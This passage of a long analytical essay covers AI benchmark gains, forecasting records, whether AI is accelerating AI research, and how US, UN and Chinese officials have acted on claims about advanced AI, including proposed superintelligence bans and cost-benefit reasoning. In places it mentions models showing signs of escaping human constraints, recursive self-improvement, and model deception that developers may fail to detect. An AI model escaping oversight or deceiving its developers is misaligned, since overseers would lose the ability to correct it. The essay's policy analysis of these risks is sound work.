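ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet and colleagues designed it so that memorised answers would be of little use. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) they reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 per cent, according to the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test.

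The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

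These results are strong evidence against the view that current methods had stalled. Newport had written that the best coding models struggled to get beyond simple demonstrations, but AI now writes more than three quarters of Google DeepMind's production code. The results do not prove that the same methods will lead to AGI. The system that scored 41.3 per cent still fell short on most projects, and a client may not know in advance which ones. Freelance projects also come with a written brief and a clear end, unlike much of the work in a permanent job.

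### Who forecast best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thought listeners could have corrected for this by taking "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

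Todd included his own mistakes. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 per cent that September. He says he had underrated how benchmark scores tend to grow, since a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, for example, doubled four times in 13 months.

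The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

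Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. The lack of disruption so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption, though that account has been tested for only a short time. Superforecasters underestimated revenue, however. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

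Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in this verdict. The phrase "almost everyone" is also a little too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were mostly close. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. That median was higher than Todd's own forecast for a year later.

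### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could accelerate sharply. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems design their own successors. Two reports from autumn 2026 reached different conclusions about whether there were early signs of acceleration.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the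 acceleration to AI, but this estimate was quite uncertain. On those figures, Anthropic's rate of improvement would have risen by a factor of only about 1.2 without AI's help.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR relied largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, partly because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may also still have to wait for experiments to finish, so their work as a whole would speed up by less.

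The estimate has other weaknesses, most of which METR pointed out. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models.

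The result surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant speed-up in the company's research as a whole. The Russian technology site iXBT described the evidence in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The finding rested on a survey of 12 senior staff, so METR's doubts about such surveys apply to it too. The share of code changes that staff handed entirely to AI agents had risen from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September, but people still worked on the rest, chose the research directions and diagnosed problems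 in training.

Google DeepMind's internal index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 per cent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been chance. It could also have been real, because a few months of data can hide a moderate speed-up. The increase matches the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two reports may differ less than they appear to. The companies also use different indices, and Anthropic may have got more out of AI. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in the same week that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors, which is compatible with a small effect on the overall pace.

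### Why the argument about catastrophe has moved less

The new evidence bears unequally on the four sceptical positions.

| Position | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot think as people do | Success at tasks that seemed to require thought | Whether good performance amounts to thinking |
| Current methods will not produce AGI | Both test scores, and new mathematics | Work that is long, vague or hard to check |
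| AGI will take decades and spread slowly | Capability ahead of most forecasts, with little effect on output or jobs | How quickly organisations will adopt it |
| Superintelligence would not be catastrophic | Little direct evidence | Whether people could control it or recover from a failure |

Suppose two people agree that superintelligence is 90 per cent likely to be possible and, if so, 20 per cent likely to arrive by 2035. One thinks it would then have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other thinks one in 1,000. Multiplying the three factors gives overall risks of 1.8 per cent and 0.018 per cent. Both then raise the chance of arrival to 60 per cent because of the test results. Their estimates of the overall risk triple, to 5.4 per cent and 0.054 per cent, but still differ by a factor of 100.

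Faster progress can indirectly affect the estimate of harm. LeCun's optimism depends on capabilities advancing gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up. If development doubles in speed while testing a defence or passing a law takes as long as before, defenders have half as much time at each stage. That weakens his premise but doesn't refute it, because progress at twice the speed may still be gradual enough.

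LeCun also assumed that advances would spread quickly through the industry. METR's report gives some reason to doubt this, since Anthropic had several unreleased models and was withholding the causes of its speed-up. But this does not show that Anthropic can keep those causes secret for long.

More direct evidence would come from testing whether developers can detect deception in their models, or whether defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI. But researchers can test only existing systems, and the two sides disagree partly about whether the results would hold for a far more capable one.

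### Changing a claim after the result

Sceptics of AI progress have often named a task that machines could not do, then named another once a machine had done it. In 2016 Etzioni pointed out that AI systems routinely failed a science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. After Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted a breakthrough in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus also argues that predictions of imminent AGI have been far off the mark. He could be right about AGI even if he was wrong about mathematics, so his record on one is not enough to judge his claims about the other.

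People who expect rapid change revise their claims too. Newport accuses those who worry about superintelligence of moving from "if" to "when" after ChatGPT appeared, without supplying the missing argument. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that computers would make radiologists unnecessary within five years, but there are still plenty of radiologists. Hinton now calls the forecast "way early", according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He says cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his view of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone.

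Hinton's revision is reasonable. He admitted the error and identified the premises that had failed, and others can check his explanation against the number of scans. The error should also make him and his listeners more cautious about other forecasts that predict the end of a profession from a machine's skill at one task.

Replacing a test that machines have passed isn't necessarily evasive, since a test that everyone passes can't measure further progress. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. A critic can fairly object to the adapted set-up, or to the scores if there is evidence that the developers trained on the answers. Such objections are more convincing from someone who raised them before the result.

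A critic who called a test decisive beforehand should become much more confident that AGI is near if a machine passes it. Suppose the critic thinks AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and that a machine is 90 per cent likely to pass the test soon if AGI is that close. If the critic thought a pass only 5 per cent likely when AGI is further off, a pass should raise the estimate to about 67 per cent. If the critic thought it 50 per cent likely, the estimate should rise only to about 17 per cent. Either view of the test may be reasonable, but the critic should not switch between them after a pass without learning something new about the test. Similarly, someone whose predicted date for AGI passes without it arriving needs a new reason to add five years and stay just as confident.

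Some people on both sides have made switching harder by writing down their tests. In a later article, Etzioni listed signs that AGI might be coming, including fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. The post adds that anyone who deploys such cars and doctors will already have solved small versions of the safety problem, although those solutions might not work for AGI.

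*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) goes further by attaching probabilities to its forecasts. It lists an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gives AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of doing each harder one. One of the easier tasks is to play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. If the probabilities are well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If it did all ten, the forecaster would have good reason to expect faster progress the next year, and if it did none, slower progress. Ten tasks are too few to prove much about anyone's judgement, but readers can see what the forecaster expected before the results came in.

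## How governments have acted on claims about advanced AI

While researchers argued about when AGI would arrive and whether it would be dangerous, governments issued orders, negotiated chip sales and restricted products. Officials often cited experts who agreed with them, but this does not show that those experts caused the policy. A belief cannot have caused a decision that came before it, and even when the belief came first, officials may have wanted the policy for other reasons or reacted to something that happened in between.

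### Decades away in 2016

The Obama White House set out its position in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In the covering letter, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence in the next 20 years. The council wrote that private-sector experts agreed artificial general intelligence was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

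The experts agreed less than this suggests. In a footnote, the council gave estimates for the arrival of general AI ranging from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries later. It also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave a 50 percent chance of general AI by 2040.

The council had a better argument that did not depend on timing. It thought the right near-term policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It wanted the government to tackle existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on longer-term ones. This reasoning is sensible for cheap measures that are useful in any case, but it does not work for a halt in development, which would be very expensive and would make much less sense if superintelligence were impossible or harmless.

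The government had asked for comments before writing the report, and received 161. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces some of those about long-term risks. MIRI warns about superintelligence, so its selection may not be typical. The main American AI association wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that "false perceptions of threat" should not curtail research. A group of AI specialists in the Association for Computing Machinery said that superhuman AI was decades away and "might never be realized". The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Manuel Beltran of Boeing was more worried, and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

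The sceptical comments may well have influenced the council's wording, since it openly deferred to expert opinion. They are much less likely to have changed what the government did, because by the council's own reasoning, it would have recommended nearly the same policies if it had found the fears convincing.

The council did want the government to watch for signs of AGI. Some researchers suggested looking for a single system that could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as all the ordinary housecleaning. Others suggested looking for a single method that replaced several, or a solution to a specific problem, such as applying what a system learned from one task to another. In an interview that MIRI quotes, President Obama also saw "some prudence" in choosing benchmarks. His plan relied on slow progress, because he expected people to see general AI coming over three to five decades, if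 it came at all, and work out what to do.

### One voice at the United Nations

In May 2023, AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no probability or date, so someone could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely.

On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that "these scientists and experts" had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). The statement they had signed made a weaker claim, that both risks were priorities, which doesn't mean they are equally dangerous. Guterres also didn't mention experts who disagreed, such as Yann LeCun, so listeners could easily have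 concluded that the whole field agreed. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, a newspaper report by Massoud (2023), attributed the comparison to Guterres himself.

Guterres had called the press conference to present proposals for a voluntary code of conduct on misinformation. The proposals dealt mainly with hate and lies online, so people could support them without believing in superintelligence. He said that new fears about AI "must not distract us" from the damage already happening.

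When reporters asked about AI, Guterres promised an AI advisory body. He also said he was about to appoint a scientific advisory board, which later produced the UN brief on mirror life. He liked the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but said only member states could create one.

The warnings probably made these plans easier to defend. Guterres remarked that the people developing AI were the first to say it needed regulation. But he had already been calling for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and a reporter noted that he had been speaking about AI for quite a long time. The 2023 statement seems to have raised the priority of an issue the UN was already interested in.

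### Two presidents and the race with China

Belief in imminent AGI may have had more influence on President Biden's policy towards China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. Many people in Washington came to believe that AGI would arrive soon, that it would arrive suddenly, and that it would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. If all three beliefs are true, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and denying China advanced chips looks urgent. Oppenheimer reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb once a working design made a Soviet one seem inevitable.

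Excitement about ChatGPT does not explain why the United States first imposed broad restrictions on selling AI chips to China, because it did so in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. The excitement may help to explain why Biden's officials kept tightening the controls.

President Trump's officials later relied on the opposite belief. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, which disappointed many people. Two days later David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

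Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted Sacks's whole post. He argued that if AI could rapidly improve itself, one company's model would have left the others behind. Instead, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and their models were developing different strengths. He called AGI overhyped but admitted "this could change".

Similar scores are reasonable evidence that no company was far ahead in August 2025. They are little evidence of when AGI will arrive, because several companies could reach it at about the same time. Sacks welcomed the competition as a safeguard against one company or government controlling everything, but it would not protect against a fault that all the models shared.

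In a post quoted in *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". One product launch can make a forecast of AGI by 2027 or 2030 less likely, but it cannot disprove it. GPT-5 was a poor test even of whether such forecasts had become less likely, because OpenAI had designed it partly to be cheap to run. Some of the apparent evidence against AGI also came from how OpenAI named its models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, the company might have avoided the bad headlines by giving the name GPT-5 to its earlier o3 model.

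The order of events shows how little the policy depended on GPT-5.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety testing |
| February | Vice President JD Vance criticises "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris |
| May | The administration strikes a deal on AI chips with the United Arab Emirates |
| August | OpenAI releases GPT-5, and Sacks and Krishnan dismiss imminent AGI |
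| August | Trump agrees to let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the sales |
| September | Krishnan defines winning the AI race as market share |

Krishnan explained the September position in an interview for Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and said "the metric is market share". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued earlier that day that selling chips to China would help Chinese companies improve their models. Krishnan replied that the sales would take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and slow their progress.

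Analysts told the Financial Times that Washington had switched its focus to market share because it no longer considered AGI a risk. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this explanation because the administration had already been pursuing market share for months. He strongly opposes the policy, but the dates support his objection. GPT-5's reception gave officials a new justification for a policy they already wanted.

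The belief that GPT-5 had failed might still have made the policy harder to oppose. Mowshowitz quotes Dave Kasten, who said that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. This is an anecdote, and nobody has shown that the belief changed a vote or an order.

In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025) complains that promoters of superintelligence also cite its supposedly imminent arrival as a reason to spend less on problems such as climate change, which they say it will solve. Donovan, who used to work in the White House science office, fears that governments will already have moved the money by the time the promise fails. He suspects that some promoters want those cuts for political reasons. He offers little evidence about anyone's motives, but he is right that a forecast can affect budgets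 long before anyone can check it.

### A model that could break into computers

Trump's officials became much more interested in safety in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview of Mythos, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House opposed a plan to extend access to 120 companies, and the National Security Agency used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change of attitude to Mythos. (Its columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

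Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security, a publication on law and national security.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reported that Trump had taken calls from Sacks and technology executives. According to Just Security, he called off the signing because he feared the order would slow American companies in their competition with China.

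The US president signed a revised order on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes from the May draft. The draft had let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before its developer released it to other trusted partners. The final order reduced the limit to 30 days, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The final order also gave the Secretary of Commerce a role in the consultations.

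In the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump still refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The review was voluntary, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". But the order called for a government benchmark to measure when a model's abilities had become dangerous, which a compulsory system would also need.

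The stated aims of the policy, published in the Federal Register (2026), are to harden government and private computer systems against outside threats and to protect American inventions from theft. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. Officials could accept all this and still think AGI is a distant fantasy.

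Mythos therefore let the government act without settling the dispute over AGI, much as nanoparticles in sunscreen had given British regulators something to work on while assemblers remained speculative. The comparison is inexact because a model that can break into computers by itself is at least some evidence of progress towards more general abilities, whereas nanoparticles were not a step towards an assembler. Platformer's phrase "doomer moment" is still too strong, because an official who worries about hackers may not believe that AI could cause human extinction.

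The earlier warnings may have helped indirectly. The office that the government chose to review the models began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, which his concerns about AI had helped to create. Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025 and complained that national security had been used to justify regulation, but the office survived. Less than a year later, officials who had dismissed Biden's concerns were relying on it.

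### From voluntary review to licensing in practice

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

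Many observers concluded that companies now needed permission to release a model, whatever the order said. In late June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* called this arrangement an involuntary licensing system. That October, the legal publication Lawfare reached a similar view in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

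OpenAI's restricted launch looks like licensing, since the government vetted customers before a general release. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so its case was closer to a product recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result arbitrary because the government had acted after the release and without clear rules. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to how it had acted.

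Companies could not easily find out what the rules were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reported that the administration finalised its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

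The best explanation for the change in policy is that Mythos demonstrated dangerous abilities. The change came soon after the preview, officials gave cyberattacks as the reason, and some of the measures applied to several companies. Other explanations may account for some of what happened.

Sacks had recently left his post as AI adviser, which may have weakened the opponents of regulation. But he apparently still had enough influence to help delay the May order, so his departure cannot explain everything. Trump's supporters were also increasingly unhappy about data centres. That might make a president less eager to side with AI companies, but it would not explain why the order focused on computer security.

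The government may have had another motive for its June action against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the administration had tried to label it a risk to military supply chains. A comment in Transformer suggested that the June action was part of this feud and that officials were not really that frightened of the model. The feud might explain why the government treated Anthropic so harshly, but not why it put pressure on OpenAI two weeks later.

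Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* doubts that the order marked a new approach, because Trump had always preferred to govern through broad personal discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly described a "shadow AI policy" made through decisions about individual companies. These accounts explain how the government intervened well, but they explain less well why it did so in 2026, since Trump had the same habits in 2025, when his officials were dismissing concerns about safety.

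### A warning in a Communist Party journal

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

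An essay in a party journal suggests what senior officials are willing to have discussed, but it is not a law. China's economic planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Governments have many reasons to want such standards, including preventing fraud and keeping political control, so the appearance of both statements in the same month does not show that fear of an intelligence explosion caused the legislative plans.

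The essay weakens one argument against restraint in Washington, that China would never take the danger seriously. It is only slight evidence that China would accept a binding limit, because a government gives up almost nothing by publishing a warning.

### Banning something nobody has built

Another public statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

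Under the 2025 proposal, development would stay illegal without a consensus on safety. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as Adamala and colleagues did for mirror life. In 2016, by contrast, the White House treated an apparent consensus that AGI was distant as a reason to do little. Experts disagree so much about AI that a consensus on safety might not form for decades, even if the technology could be made safe.

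No government adopted the proposal in the months that followed, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department to oversee the field.

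Legislatures can ban something that does not exist, as several American states did when they banned human cloning before anyone had cloned a person. But a clone is fairly easy to define, as a genetic copy of someone else. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and Donovan points out that it is unclear how anyone would measure it. A company needs to know what is illegal before it spends billions of dollars, and a court needs some way to decide whether the company broke the law.

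A ban that covers only superintelligence would also come too late to be useful. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its opponents fear, inspectors who discover that a company has built one may be unable to do anything about it.

Supporters of a ban reply that the law can cover precursors, meaning the materials, activities or abilities that come before the feared machine. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an international agreement that takes this approach. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer could use to train a model:

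| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

Because a developer could hide a training run, the agreement would also control chips. It would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

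The limits are fairly consistent with each other. An H100 at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a secret training run would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A violator could therefore do some unapproved training with a small cluster, but would need many more chips to exceed the upper limit quickly.

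Limiting computing power solves much of the problem of definition, since inspectors can count chips without deciding what intelligence is. Nuclear weapons are controlled in a similar way, through uranium and plutonium, but physicists know that a nuclear bomb needs those materials and roughly how much, whereas nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose low limits because they think setting a limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

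Low limits would affect ordinary products. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see this as a large and certain loss with little benefit.

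The limits would also weaken as researchers found more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, twice the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. The draft therefore also restricts some research on AI methods. This restriction would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas can be shared by email. In the United States, it might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

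Sanders and Casar's bill focuses on a system's traits, which are closer to what people fear than the amount of computing is. But developers may discover a trait only by testing a finished model, after they have already built what the bill forbids. A list of traits can also be too broad. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

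That month Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target an activity, so inspectors could in principle look for it before a superintelligence existed. But AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so the law would have to specify how much a model may help design its successor.

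## Rules that do not depend on settling the dispute

Legislators who cannot find out whether a technology is feasible still have to vote on measures against it. They can often vote sensibly by asking how likely the catastrophe would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, and L the loss it would cause. A restriction costs C, including the benefits people give up, and removes a share e of the risk. It therefore reduces the expected loss by p × e × L, and is worth taking if that is more than C:

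p > C / (eL)

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and each measure would halve the risk.

| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 500 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 5 |

Ruth and Omar, the hypothetical experts in the first section, put the probability at one in 100 and one in 1,000. Both should support the $100 million measure and oppose the trillion-dollar one. They disagree only about the $10 billion measure, because its break-even probability falls between their estimates. A third expert who put the probability at one in three would also support the $100 million measure, but would disagree with Ruth and Omar about the trillion-dollar one. Feasibility disputes therefore matter most for expensive measures. A sceptic who put the probability below one in 50,000 could reject even the cheapest measure,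 but such a low figure is hard to defend because the sceptic's own argument might be flawed.

The value of e can matter as much as p. A country or company that stops work while its rivals continue may remove only 5 per cent of the risk, and the $10 billion measure is then justified only if the probability is above one in 50. If a careful developer's withdrawal left the field to careless ones, e could be negative, and no probability would justify the measure.

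One objection is that the formula can justify almost anything if the loss is large enough. If someone values humanity's survival at a million times $10 trillion, the trillion-dollar measure becomes worthwhile at a probability of one in five million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you believe the mugger, a big enough promise makes the expected value of handing over the wallet positive.

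One reply is that a bigger story is not better evidence. A storyteller who adds three zeros to the death toll has given the listener no reason to keep p the same, and the listener may reasonably lower it as fast as L rises. Restrictions can also cause disasters. A ban on a biological method might delay the vaccine for an equally terrible pandemic. If the restriction adds r to the probability of a loss as large as L, the test becomes

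pe − r > C / L

When p is one in a billion, nobody can tell whether pe is larger than r. Governments also face many stories at once. Responding to a thousand of them at $100 billion each would use up most of a year's world economic output, so officials have to rank them by how much expected loss each dollar prevents.

Some people would ignore every probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. This rule is easy to apply but arbitrary, and an advocate could divide one serious risk into many small ones that all fall below the limit. The other replies are better, but they work mainly against invented threats and do little against warnings about AI, where many specialists give probabilities of several per cent.

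### Whether speculation wastes attention

Debating a technology also takes attention, and Nordmann thought ethicists were using theirs badly. He aimed his "if and then" complaint especially at debates about human enhancement. It is reasonable to say that if people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. Nordmann objected to moving from there to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, because nobody had shown that the research could succeed.

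Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann compared this to the argument of creationists who want their doctrine taught because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. He argued that governments had looked for ways to stop global warming only after convincing themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible.

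The comparison with creationism seems unfair, because Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Another of Nordmann's examples has also aged badly. Paralysed patients using brain implants had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the draft minutes of a workshop suggested that they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann doubted that any existing trend led there. In 2023 two teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into words at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but it was a better guide than his dismissal. (The implants read the brain's commands to the muscles used in speech, so he was right that this is different from reading thoughts.)

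The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was a distraction from the real issue. If ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, she argued, scientists would have no ethical guidance on the direction of their research, and ethicists would have to abandon some of their most important projects. She thought people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, which can include preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

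Grunwald took a position between them. He accepted that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. But he called it exploratory philosophy and said it could not be applied ethics. *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* defends speculation partly as a first step towards practical work.

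Roache has the better argument when only a small amount of attention is at stake. Suppose a $1 million study has a one in 100 chance of leading to a cheap measure that halves the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The study then reduces the risk by an average of 0.5% (e = 0.005), so it is worth funding if the catastrophe is more likely than one in 50,000. Nordmann's complaint is still a good reason for the study to examine whether the technology is feasible. Detailed rules for life after the technology arrives can usually wait.

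### Acting early or late

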